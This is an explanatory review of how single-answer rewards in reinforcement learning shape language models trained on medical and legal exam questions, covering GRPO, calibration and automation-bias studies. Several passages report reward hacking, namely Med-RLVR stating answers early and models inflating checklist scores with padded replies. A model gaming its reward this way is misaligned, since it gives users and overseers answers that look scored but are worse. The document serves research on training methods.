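# Single-Answer Rewards and Expert Uncertainty in Medicine and Law

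## How one keyed answer becomes a reward, and what experts say instead

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, the program compares that answer with a stored reference, and a match earns a reward. Developers first used the method mainly for mathematics and programming. Since early 2025, researchers have also applied it to medicine and law, mostly using exam questions, because exams come with answer keys. The key normally gives one answer per question (the keyed answer), and the usual reward (a single-answer reward) is 1 if the model's answer matches it and 0 otherwise.

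In practice, a doctor with a new patient tends to work from a list of possible diagnoses, and a lawyer often first tells a client that the result depends on something the client has not mentioned. Researchers disagree about whether training a model on medicine or law with an answer key makes it overconfident and stops it from giving such answers, and about whether a different reward would work better. Most of that disagreement depends on details of the training procedure, so this section begins with that procedure.

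### From exam question to reward

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models. Before then, a common approach was to score a model's answers with a second model trained on human preferences. The Tulu team replaced the second model with a function that checked each answer and gave a fixed reward for a correct one and none for any other. The method became famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which DeepSeek-AI rewarded a model only for correct final answers and proper formatting. During training, the model's accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to write longer reasoning in which it checked its own steps.

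Medicine has large sets of questions in the same format. The two standard ones are MedQA and MedMCQA. MedQA draws on licensing exams such as the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes MedMCQA as almost 200,000 questions in 21 subjects from Indian entrance exams. For law, *Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drew on 26,365 multiple-choice questions from JEC-QA, a public Chinese dataset, and another 1,700 from China's National Judicial Examination, the counterpart of a bar exam.

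Some training sets have no answer options. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, includes a small training run in which the model writes a diagnosis in free text and a second language model marks it right or wrong. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes using exact matching for answers with a fixed form and a judging model for answers whose wording can vary. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), the researchers removed the options from MedQA's 12,723 questions and used the text of the keyed option as the reference. These methods allow more variation in wording, but each question still has only one right answer.

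### Eight attempts at one question

Here is a shortened MedQA question. A 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, has had burning on urination for a day. She has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. Which treatment is best: ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline, nitrofurantoin or none of the above? The keyed answer is nitrofurantoin.

The most common training algorithm for such questions is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It makes the model answer the same question several times and compares the attempts with one another. Suppose the model makes eight attempts. Three choose nitrofurantoin, two choose ampicillin, one chooses ceftriaxone, one chooses "none of the above", and one names no drug and asks for a urine culture first. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the group average is 0.375. GRPO then gives each attempt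 an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation here is about 0.48, so each nitrofurantoin answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the other five gets about −0.77. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the three nitrofurantoin answers more likely and answers like the other five less likely. To keep each step small, it caps how far one update can shift the odds of an answer and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The cycle repeats with the next batch of questions, usually for thousands of steps.

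The request for a urine culture gets the same −0.77 as the wrong drugs. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that this reward scores abstaining the same as being wrong, which is the basis for the argument that it favours guessing.

The advantage also applies to the whole attempt. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that a reward on the outcome is zero at every step except the last. In the simplest form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) then gets the score of the final answer. If an attempt contains a sensible comparison of ampicillin and nitrofurantoin but ends on the wrong letter, both the comparison and the letter become less likely. This may average out over many questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning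 in Base LLMs* (2025) contains a proof that GRPO on average makes correct reasoning more likely, assuming that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. That assumption is probably safe for most exam questions, but the gap between the two is smaller when there are only six options, since a blind guess is right one time in six.

The size of an attempt's advantage also depends on the rest of the group. If seven of the eight attempts match the key, each of the seven gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the other gets about −2.65, seven times as large in the opposite direction. If all eight match, or all eight miss, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) tries to fix this weakness. Developers therefore look for questions of medium difficulty. *InfiMed2* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a medical model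 on 19,529 questions about images and 2,000 USMLE-style text questions, with eight attempts at each, and gave priority to questions that the model got right three to five times out of eight. Its reward was weighted 90% on accuracy and 10% on format. Eight is a modest group size, since DeepSeek-AI used 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and the DeepSeekMath team used 64.

### Med-RLVR and a legal counterpart

*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), released by Microsoft Research that February, was an early test of the method in medicine. It trained a small general model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 MedQA questions, using only the questions and their keyed letters. The model earned 1 for the keyed letter, 0 for any other letter, and −1 for a reply in the wrong format. The training used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the advantage with a separately trained model instead of a group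 average.

The trained model did about as well on MedQA as one that had learned by imitating the keyed answers directly. It did about 8 percentage points better than that model on 818 health questions from a different test, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned to reason and had not merely picked up shortcuts. But partway through training, the model began to state the answer in the first line of its "reasoning" and justify it afterwards. The researchers classed this as reward hacking, meaning that a model earns reward by exploiting the scoring method without doing the intended task. When they tried to penalise it, the model revealed the answer early in other ways. They also did not see the self-checking that others had reported in mathematics. When they subtracted points for wrong answers, accuracy fell slightly and the hacking increased. The experiment showed that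 a letter key alone was enough to train on, but it is best read as history because it used one small model from early 2025. Zhang and colleagues themselves call multiple-choice questions a synthetic setting that does not capture the complexity of practical medical tasks.

Unilaw-R1 is a legal model of the same kind, with 7 billion parameters and trained with GRPO. Its reward has three parts: accuracy (1 or 0, weight 0.9), format (1 or 0, weight 0.1) and "legal validity" (0, 1 or 2, weight 0.1), for which a second model grades the reasoning. The second model awards points for consistency with the standard answer, so the legal validity score also depends on the key and does not make room for a well-argued answer that differs from it. Some questions have more than one correct option, and for these the model must reproduce the exact combination of letters in the key.

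### What doctors and lawyers answer instead

Two invented cases will help to compare a key with what practice calls for. In the chest-pain case, a patient arrives with pain in the chest, and on the evidence so far the probabilities are:

| Condition | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 0.55 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle) | 0.30 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) | 0.10 |
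| Aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) | 0.05 |

These numbers describe no real patient and should not guide anyone's care. They serve only to make later calculations concrete.

An exam writer who had to key this question would choose reflux or add details until one answer stood out. A doctor would list all four in order of likelihood or urgency. This list, called the differential diagnosis, is a routine part of medical work. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) says that a working diagnosis may be a list or a single condition, and that clinicians typically consider more than one possibility and narrow the list as information comes in. It also says they should tell the patient the working diagnosis and how uncertain it is.

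The doctor would also act on the list before settling on a diagnosis. An electrocardiogram and a blood test for heart damage would raise or lower the 0.30 considerably, so the most useful reply may be a request for those tests. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians who cannot yet commit to a diagnosis take a fuller history, order tests, refer the patient, arrange close follow-up, admit the patient to hospital, try a treatment to see whether it works, or put off the decision. This last option is a form of abstention, and it is sometimes the right choice. The review also warns that handling uncertainty badly can delay diagnoses or lead to needless tests, so a model that always asked for one more test would be no improvement.

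In the rent case, a tenant asks whether she may withhold rent because the heater is broken, without saying where she lives. Some jurisdictions let a tenant withhold rent for a serious defect, often on conditions such as written notice and time for the landlord to make the repair. In others, a tenant who stops paying risks eviction no matter how cold the flat is. A simple "yes" or "no" would be correct for some tenants and harmful to others. A competent lawyer would either ask where she lives or give a conditional answer that states the result for each set of facts and says which fact decides between them. A lawyer who answers this way may be entirely sure of the law but not know where the tenant lives.

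### Four reasons for not giving one answer

A refusal to commit can thus have quite different causes, which medical writers sort in several ways. *A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents* summarises Han and colleagues' taxonomy, which distinguishes probability (the event may or may not happen), ambiguity (the probability itself is imprecise) and complexity (the probability depends on many factors, often unknown ones). For training a model, it is more useful to sort uncertainty by what would remove it, because that determines which reply should be rewarded.

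| Reason | Example | Would more information remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks knowledge | The model has not learned that different blood pressures in the two arms can point to aortic dissection | Yes, from a textbook, a search or further training |
| The case lacks facts | The chest-pain patient has had no electrocardiogram; the tenant gave no address | Yes, if somebody can obtain the missing fact |
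| Several answers are acceptable | Two drugs would suit the reflux patient equally well | No |
| Experts dispute the standard | Cardiologists disagree over how small a risk justifies sending the patient home; courts in one place have split over whether a broken heater excuses the rent | No amount of detail about the case would; new research or a binding ruling might |

Missing facts are the easiest to recognise in real consultations. In *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia*, a study of conversations in memory clinics, one doctor tells a patient, "we have too little information yet to determine what is going on." But about half of the expressions of uncertainty in those conversations concerned the future, such as how fast a disease would progress. Those facts do not exist yet, which limits the "yes" in the table. *Manifestations and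 implications of uncertainty for improving healthcare systems* makes the general point that information can often reduce uncertainty but cannot eliminate it.

Where several answers are acceptable, the word "uncertainty" is slightly misleading, since a doctor may know everything relevant and still see two good treatments. *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education* counts this as therapeutic uncertainty, with several reasonable options that differ in their risks, their benefits and the values they serve. A patient's preference can settle the choice without making the rejected option an error. Disputes over the standard are more fundamental, because the experts disagree about what would count as a correct answer. Theories of legal indeterminacy bear on how common such disputes are in law, because they concern whether the accepted legal materials always determine one result.

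A single-answer reward ignores these distinctions. It gives 0 to a model that asks for the tenant's address, a model that offers the second of two good drugs, and a model that never learned the pharmacology. Stated confidence, the probability a model gives that its answer is right, recovers only part of the lost information. "Reflux, 0.55" could mean that the patient needs a test or that the model doesn't know enough medicine. Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their theory of confidence rewards does not separate the two.

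### Calibration and how to measure it

Most studies of overconfidence still examine stated confidence, and they measure its calibration, which is how closely it matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model states 0.8 confidence in each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. If only sixty are, the model is overconfident.

Two measures recur in the literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. Damani and colleagues use ten groups. The Brier score squares the difference between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then averages the results. Lower is better for both.

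Suppose three models each answer ten exam questions and each gets six right. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on five answers (three right), 0.6 on five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| B | 0.6 on all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.8 on five answers (four right), 0.4 on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 |

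Model A gets three answers right and two wrong in each confidence group, so accuracy is 0.6 in both. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 0.9 group and zero in the 0.6 group. Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, each correct answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, each correct answer contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The total is 2.85, and dividing by ten gives 0.285.

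Models B and C show why researchers report both ECE and the Brier score. Both models are perfectly calibrated by ECE, but model B gives every answer the same confidence, so a doctor can't use that figure to decide which answers to double-check. Model C's less confident answers are more likely to be wrong, and the Brier score reflects this difference. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. In the chest-pain case, a model that answers "reflux" with a confidence of 0.55 has an expected Brier score of about 0.25. With a confidence of 0.95, its expected score is worse, at about 0.41.

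Both measures take their outcomes from the key, so the four reasons apply to them too. Suppose half of all cardiologists would send a patient home and half would not, and the exam writer keyed "send home". A model that has learned to predict exam writers' choices can state 0.95 confidence on such questions, match the key 95% of the time and record an ECE of zero, although half of the profession would reject its answers. A low ECE is good evidence that a model's stated confidence is accurate when the key is beyond dispute. The question about the tenant with the broken heater has no correct answer to calibrate against until we know where she lives.

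## The case that single-answer rewards teach overconfidence

Researchers who blame single-answer rewards for overconfidence argue that guessing earns more reward than admitting doubt, that stating a confidence level earns none, and that a model maximizes its reward by always giving the most likely answer. They also warn that clinicians may adopt a wrong answer when a model offers only one.

The chest-pain case can illustrate all three claims about the reward. Suppose a training set contains many patients whom the model cannot tell apart from this one, and each keyed answer records what the patient turned out to have. The keyed answers then follow the probabilities given earlier, from acid reflux for 55% of these patients down to aortic dissection for 5%. The model's average reward over these patients depends on how it replies:

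| The model's policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always "reflux", stating a confidence of 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always "reflux", stating a confidence of 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Each condition as often as it occurs | 0.405 |
| Always "aortic dissection" | 0.05 |
| Always "I cannot tell yet" | 0 |

The 0.405 is 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.05², because the probability that the model names each condition equals the probability that the condition is correct.

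### A guess pays better than "I cannot tell yet"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that if a grader gives each response 1 or 0 and every abstention 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. This is because some answer has at least a small chance of scoring 1, and an abstention has none. In the table, even "aortic dissection", which is wrong for 95% of these patients, scores higher on average than "I cannot tell yet". In the rent case, guessing "yes" likewise scores higher on average than asking for the tenant's address.

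Kalai and colleagues direct this argument mainly at the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They imagine two models with the same knowledge, where Model A says when it is unsure and Model B always guesses. Suppose both have the knowledge to answer 60 of 100 questions, and Model B guesses the other 40 with a one-in-four chance each time. Model B scores about 70 to Model A's 60, despite giving about 30 wrong answers to Model A's none. A developer choosing by score would pick Model B. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few tests for made-up answers will help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

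Applying the argument about tests to training takes a further step, because Kalai and colleagues assume a test-taker who knows the marking scheme and chooses the best reply, whereas GRPO only makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Both often lead to guessing. If a model makes seven blind guesses among six options and abstains once, at least one guess matches the key about 72% of the time, and the abstention then becomes less likely along with the wrong guesses. Guessing still does better on average. On a hard question with no options, all eight attempts may miss, and then training does not discourage the abstention. A model that never abstained before training cannot lose the habit. We can therefore calculate which reply scores higher, but we have to measure how much willingness to abstain a particular model loses.

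Kalai and colleagues also explain where models' wrong guesses come from. Before reinforcement learning, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text, but some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. The researchers prove that a well-calibrated model at this stage will err on such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

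A side effect described in only one case report may be like a birthday in this respect. Much of medicine is different because a doctor can often reason from physiology to an answer, so the bound is a poor guide to how often models err on clinical questions in general. But it does show why models will remain ignorant of some things, and why it matters whether later training encourages them to admit it.

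### Stated confidence earns nothing

A doctor who says "reflux, but I'm barely better than even on that" has told the patient something useful. Under a single-answer reward, that qualification doesn't change the score. As Damani and colleagues point out, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. The first two rows of the table both earn 0.55, even though one badly overstates the model's chances, and a confidence of 0.10 would earn the same.

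Over many questions, guesses are rewarded less often than well-founded answers. Training can use that difference to improve the model's choice of answer, but it creates no incentive to report the difference, because the reward doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is. This follows mathematically, and it is a serious objection in healthcare and law, which Damani and colleagues single out as fields where models must communicate uncertainty as well as be accurate.

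They also make a stronger claim, that the reward "incentivizes overconfident guessing". The reward does encourage guessing, at least where the only alternative is to abstain, but the formula alone doesn't explain the overconfidence. If an answer earns the same reward whether the model states a confidence of 0.10, 0.55 or 0.95, the formula pushes stated confidence neither up nor down. A model that was well calibrated before training could in principle stay well calibrated, so any rise in its stated confidence must have another cause.

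GRPO may teach overconfidence because it spreads credit over a whole attempt. If attempts ending in the keyed answer tend to use firmer language, such as "this is typical of reflux", and other attempts express more doubt, training makes the firm language more likely along with the correct answers. The model may then use that language on questions it gets wrong. The matching step may also contribute. If a program expects one diagnosis and the model writes "reflux or a heart problem", the program may give it 0, so training would favour replies that commit to one answer. Neither mechanism necessarily operates in every model. Damani and colleagues cite earlier work in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, but determining whether training on medical and legal answer keys has this effect requires measuring calibration.

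### Why the likeliest answer takes over

The table's third row shows a model that names each condition as often as it occurs. Anyone who asks it repeatedly can see its uncertainty, but its expected reward is only 0.405. Every time it says "aortic dissection" instead of "reflux", it trades a 0.55 chance of a reward for a 0.05 chance. The expected reward is an average of each answer's chance of being correct, weighted by how often the model gives that answer, so it cannot exceed the chance of the likeliest answer. The best policy is therefore to give the likeliest answer every time, even if the model believes it has only a 0.55 chance of being correct.

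In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) argue that training for a single correct answer can suppress plausible alternatives to the mode, or most probable answer. They give the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right of the abdomen. A clinician might suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone without yet knowing which. Only one diagnosis is true in their example, but a blood count and a urinalysis are both appropriate.

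How the reward treats these two situations depends on the key. For the diagnosis, the model does best by always naming the more common condition. For the tests, suppose the exam writer marked the blood count as correct for 60% of such patients and the urinalysis for the rest, with no medical reason for the difference. The model then does best by recommending the blood count every time, and it stops recommending the equally good urinalysis because of the exam writer's habits. If the key accepted either test, the model would earn 1 whether it always recommended the same test or alternated between them. That removes the penalty for variety but still gives the model no reason to mention both tests.

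How close a real model comes to this extreme depends partly on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the drift, where the developer chooses β and drift is measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The best policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(expected reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model starts out naming each condition as often as it occurs, a β of 1 raises the share of "reflux" replies from 0.55 to only 0.63, while a β of 0.1 raises it to about 0.95. Damani and colleagues trained without this penalty. The extra weight that GRPO gives to a rare match also changes what training maximises. A trained model therefore may or may not come close to always giving the same answer.

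A good doctor asked for exactly one diagnosis would also say "reflux" for each of these patients, so giving the likeliest answer every time is not a mistake in itself. It becomes misleading when someone takes the consistency as a sign of certainty. Researchers sometimes look for doubtful answers by asking a model the same question several times, or in several forms, and checking whether the replies disagree. Kalai and colleagues mention this method among ways to detect made-up answers. A model that samples in line with its beliefs would say "reflux" in about four or five of eight attempts, and the disagreement would be a useful warning. A model whose probability is fully concentrated on the likeliest answer says "reflux" in all eight, although 45% of these patients have something else. It may still be able to list the other conditions if asked, but the calculation does not cover that.

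### What clinicians do with a wrong suggestion

Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Single Answer Is Not Enough* that a single answer can mislead clinicians who rely on it too heavily, and that a ranked list would better reflect the uncertainty. The claim about clinicians concerns human behavior, so it needs different evidence from claims about the training method.

They cite *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) for it. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the researchers asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether the patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to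 see them without. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' own baseline. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the loss. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its explanations highlighted parts of images and its models were not language models that reason in words.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found an even larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

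More recent work with language models has found similar but smaller effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. For one group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group with unaltered advice.

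Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a situation closer to the one that worries Taveekitworachai and colleagues. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered exam-style questions alone, then saw a language model's single answer with its cited sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the single answers did considerably more good than harm. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. In 15 of those 17, the physician thought a citation supported the model's answer. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the model, so the citations may not have caused the changes.

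These studies give good evidence that wrong advice draws clinicians away from correct answers, but none of them compared a single answer with a list, so they don't show that a list would do less harm.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared single answers with ranked lists, and their result weakens the case against single answers. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work on 20 cases with no help, with a single diagnosis from GPT-4, with a ranked list of its five most likely diagnoses, or with one diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw only that diagnosis adopted it in 25.0% of cases if the explanation was correct and 30.6% if it was not. For those who saw the list, the figures were 63.3% and 80.0%. Neither format made radiologists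 significantly more accurate than those working alone, whereas step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so doctors stop searching for other diagnoses.

This comparison has weaknesses too. The two groups did not face the same errors, because GPT-4's single diagnosis was wrong for five of the 20 cases and the top item of its list was wrong for seven. In three of those seven, the correct diagnosis was further down the list, yet radiologists still tended to follow the top item. Lists of possible diagnoses can help in other settings. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, they improved the results of less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the gain.

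None of these experiments varied how the model was trained. Spitzer and colleagues, for example, obtained all their formats from GPT-4 by changing the prompt. The experiments also do not establish that a more confident tone makes doctors more likely to follow a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language has this effect, but found no study that had tested it directly.

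## The case for keeping one keyed answer

Defenders of answer keys can accept that a guess scores higher than "I cannot tell yet" and still want to train on the key. Many patients have one disease, even when their doctor can't yet tell which. A key also takes few resources to use and is harder for a model to exploit than most alternatives. Defenders add that developers can train confidence separately, and that medical students sit exams with one right answer per question and still learn to consider several possible diagnoses.

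### Doubt at the bedside and one true diagnosis

In the chest-pain case, the four probabilities describe what the doctor knows when the patient arrives. A scan of the aorta, repeated blood tests or a few weeks of follow-up would usually show what caused the pain, though some patients have two conditions at once and some never get a firm diagnosis. An answer key that records the cause found later is correct, even though nobody could have been sure of it when the patient arrived.

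Keys of this kind also contain information about uncertainty. A developer could teach a model how confident to be in a diagnosis of reflux by using the share of similar patients whose keys name it.

An exam key marks the most likely answer, which may not be certain. The National Board of Medical Examiners' guide for question writers (NBME, 2021) gives the example of a man with four days of spreading weakness and no tendon reflexes. The keyed answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. According to the guide, experts would all agree that this is the most likely diagnosis and that the other four options are somewhat likely. A question about the most likely diagnosis can therefore have one right answer even when the diagnosis is in doubt, as with the chest-pain patients, for whom the answer is always "reflux".

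This answers the objection that the key is false. But a model trained on exam keys alone can only learn how confident to be that "reflux" is the keyed answer, not that the patient has reflux.

The guide also explains why the NBME gave up questions with several right answers. Candidates had to mark every true option, but options are often neither wholly true nor wholly false, so candidates had to guess which ones the question writer counted as true. A reward for lists could have the same problem. Somebody would have to decide whether a 0.05 chance of aortic dissection is enough to put it on the reference list, and careful doctors might disagree.

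For some medical tasks, such as calculations, there is little to dispute, and a ranked list of alternative results would not be useful. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) describes training on medical calculations with a reward of 1 for a result within 1% of the value that a program computes.

### What AlphaMed gained from exam keys

*Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes perhaps the most direct case for training on keyed medical questions. Most medical reasoning models of the time first imitated worked solutions from larger commercial models. These solutions were expensive and impractical to check individually for clinical validity. Some developers instead trained on pairs of answers labeled to show which was better, but Liu and colleagues point out that medicine has no universal agreement on what makes an answer better. They therefore treat clinical ambiguity, which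 critics cite as an objection to single-answer keys, as a reason to use them.

Their model, AlphaMed, started from Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained it with GRPO on about 19,000 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, with eight attempts at each question and a plain single-answer reward. They used no worked solutions and no judging model. Accuracy rose on all six tests:

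| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7% | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| MedMCQA | 56.2% | 64.5% | 72.5% | 75.1% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 80.4% | 78.5% | 80.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 58.7% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 79.6% |
| GPQA, medical part | 42.7% | 58.4% | 55.7% | 77.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0% | 22.1% | 21.3% | 32.6% |

The final training set included no questions from the last four tests, so the model learned more than the question patterns of two exams. The smaller version also beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which was trained to imitate worked solutions from GPT-4o and scored 72.6% on MedQA.

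The quality of the key seems to matter. A program derived the answers to PubMedQA's training questions from research abstracts by looking for negations. Doubling the number of these questions left average accuracy almost unchanged, at about 55.6%, while doubling the number of MedQA questions raised it from 59.0% to 59.9%. The differences are small, and Liu and colleagues attribute them to how informative the questions are. If they are right, the case for keeping keyed answers depends mostly on having good exam questions.

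These results are strong evidence that a bare answer key can raise exam accuracy, and critics of the key can accept that. But Liu and colleagues did not measure calibration, and accuracy on single-answer questions doesn't show whether AlphaMed can still produce a good list of diagnoses. They acknowledge that closed questions may miss much of real clinical reasoning. They also found that models trained only on easy questions matched HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on several tests, which made them wonder how well such tests measure reasoning.

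### Richer rewards and how models exploit them

Checking an answer against a keyed letter takes almost no effort. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) observes that many open-ended medical questions have no comparably easy check, because an answer may be partly correct, incomplete or dangerously wrong in one place. The paper instead has three language models propose marking criteria for each question, and a fourth keep only the criteria that all three support. This process has many more steps than matching a letter, and each step can introduce errors.

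Models also learn to exploit marking criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on small models trained on medical questions, where the reward was a weighted sum of checklist items judged by a language model. The 4-billion-parameter model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the reply gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

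This happens largely because a checklist adds up the scores for its items. If one of ten equally weighted items is telling the patient to call an ambulance, a reply that gives only that advice scores 0.1, while a reply that covers the other nine items but omits it scores 0.9.

Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong judge with a panel of three leading models, using the checklist items for which the model being trained had newly begun to earn credit. With the weak judge, the share of these items that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But even with the strong judge, judges who saw no checklist preferred the model's answers from before training.

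Models can also exploit letter keys, as Med-RLVR did, or pick the right letter by luck. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) notes that the developers of two general models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, discarded multiple-choice questions or rewrote them without options, but it argues for keeping the format and writing better wrong options. Some researchers even convert other tasks into multiple choice. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) has the model choose the better of two responses, so that a program can check the choice.

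The failures above concern checklists, so they do not prove that a reward for ranked lists must fail, although a model could obviously exploit such a reward by padding its list. Checklist rewards can also be partly repaired. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8 when the reward gave credit only for complete groups of related items, and none to replies with a serious error such as delaying urgent care. That is still well below the untrained model's score, and a language model applied the criteria, so clinicians might judge the replies differently.

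An easy check can also reward an unreliable procedure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that a reward based only on the final action can favour a procedure that reaches the right answer in this case but would fail if the case changed.

### Confidence as a separate job

The best single answer for the chest-pain patient is "reflux", even if the model also reports a confidence of 0.55. Defenders of the key can therefore train the answer with a 1-or-0 reward and handle confidence in a separate model or training stage.

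*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this division. It shows that in an overconfident model, if confidence tends to be higher on correct answers, the changes that raise accuracy partly work against those that improve calibration, so a combined reward gives up some of one for the other. The paper's model writes an answer and then a confidence, and training rewards each part separately. On mathematics problems, it matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO, and its ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

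Ma and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming, where people seldom dispute the answer key. Their confidence reward also depends on whether answers match the key, so in medicine it would reflect the exam writer's opinions. They developed the method because they found that ordinary GRPO makes models overconfident. Their work therefore supports keeping the key, but it also supports the critics' view of the plain reward.

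### What human examinations suggest

The NBME's exams use only single-best-answer questions, yet the doctors who pass them write differential diagnoses every day. Having one keyed answer per question evidently doesn't stop people from learning to recognize uncertainty. Students learn from teachers and patients to list possible diagnoses, and a language model may have learned to do the same from the textbooks and case reports it was trained on before reinforcement learning.

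Examiners have long argued about whether to penalize wrong answers. Under "number-right" scoring, only correct answers count, so everyone should guess. Under negative marking, or "formula scoring", a wrong answer costs something and a blank costs nothing. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* gives the usual formula:

score = correct answers − (wrong answers / number of wrong options per question)

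With five options, a blind guess has a 1/5 chance of gaining a mark and a 4/5 chance of losing a quarter of a mark, so it gains nothing on average. A student who can rule out two options and guesses among the other three gains 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/6 of a mark on average.

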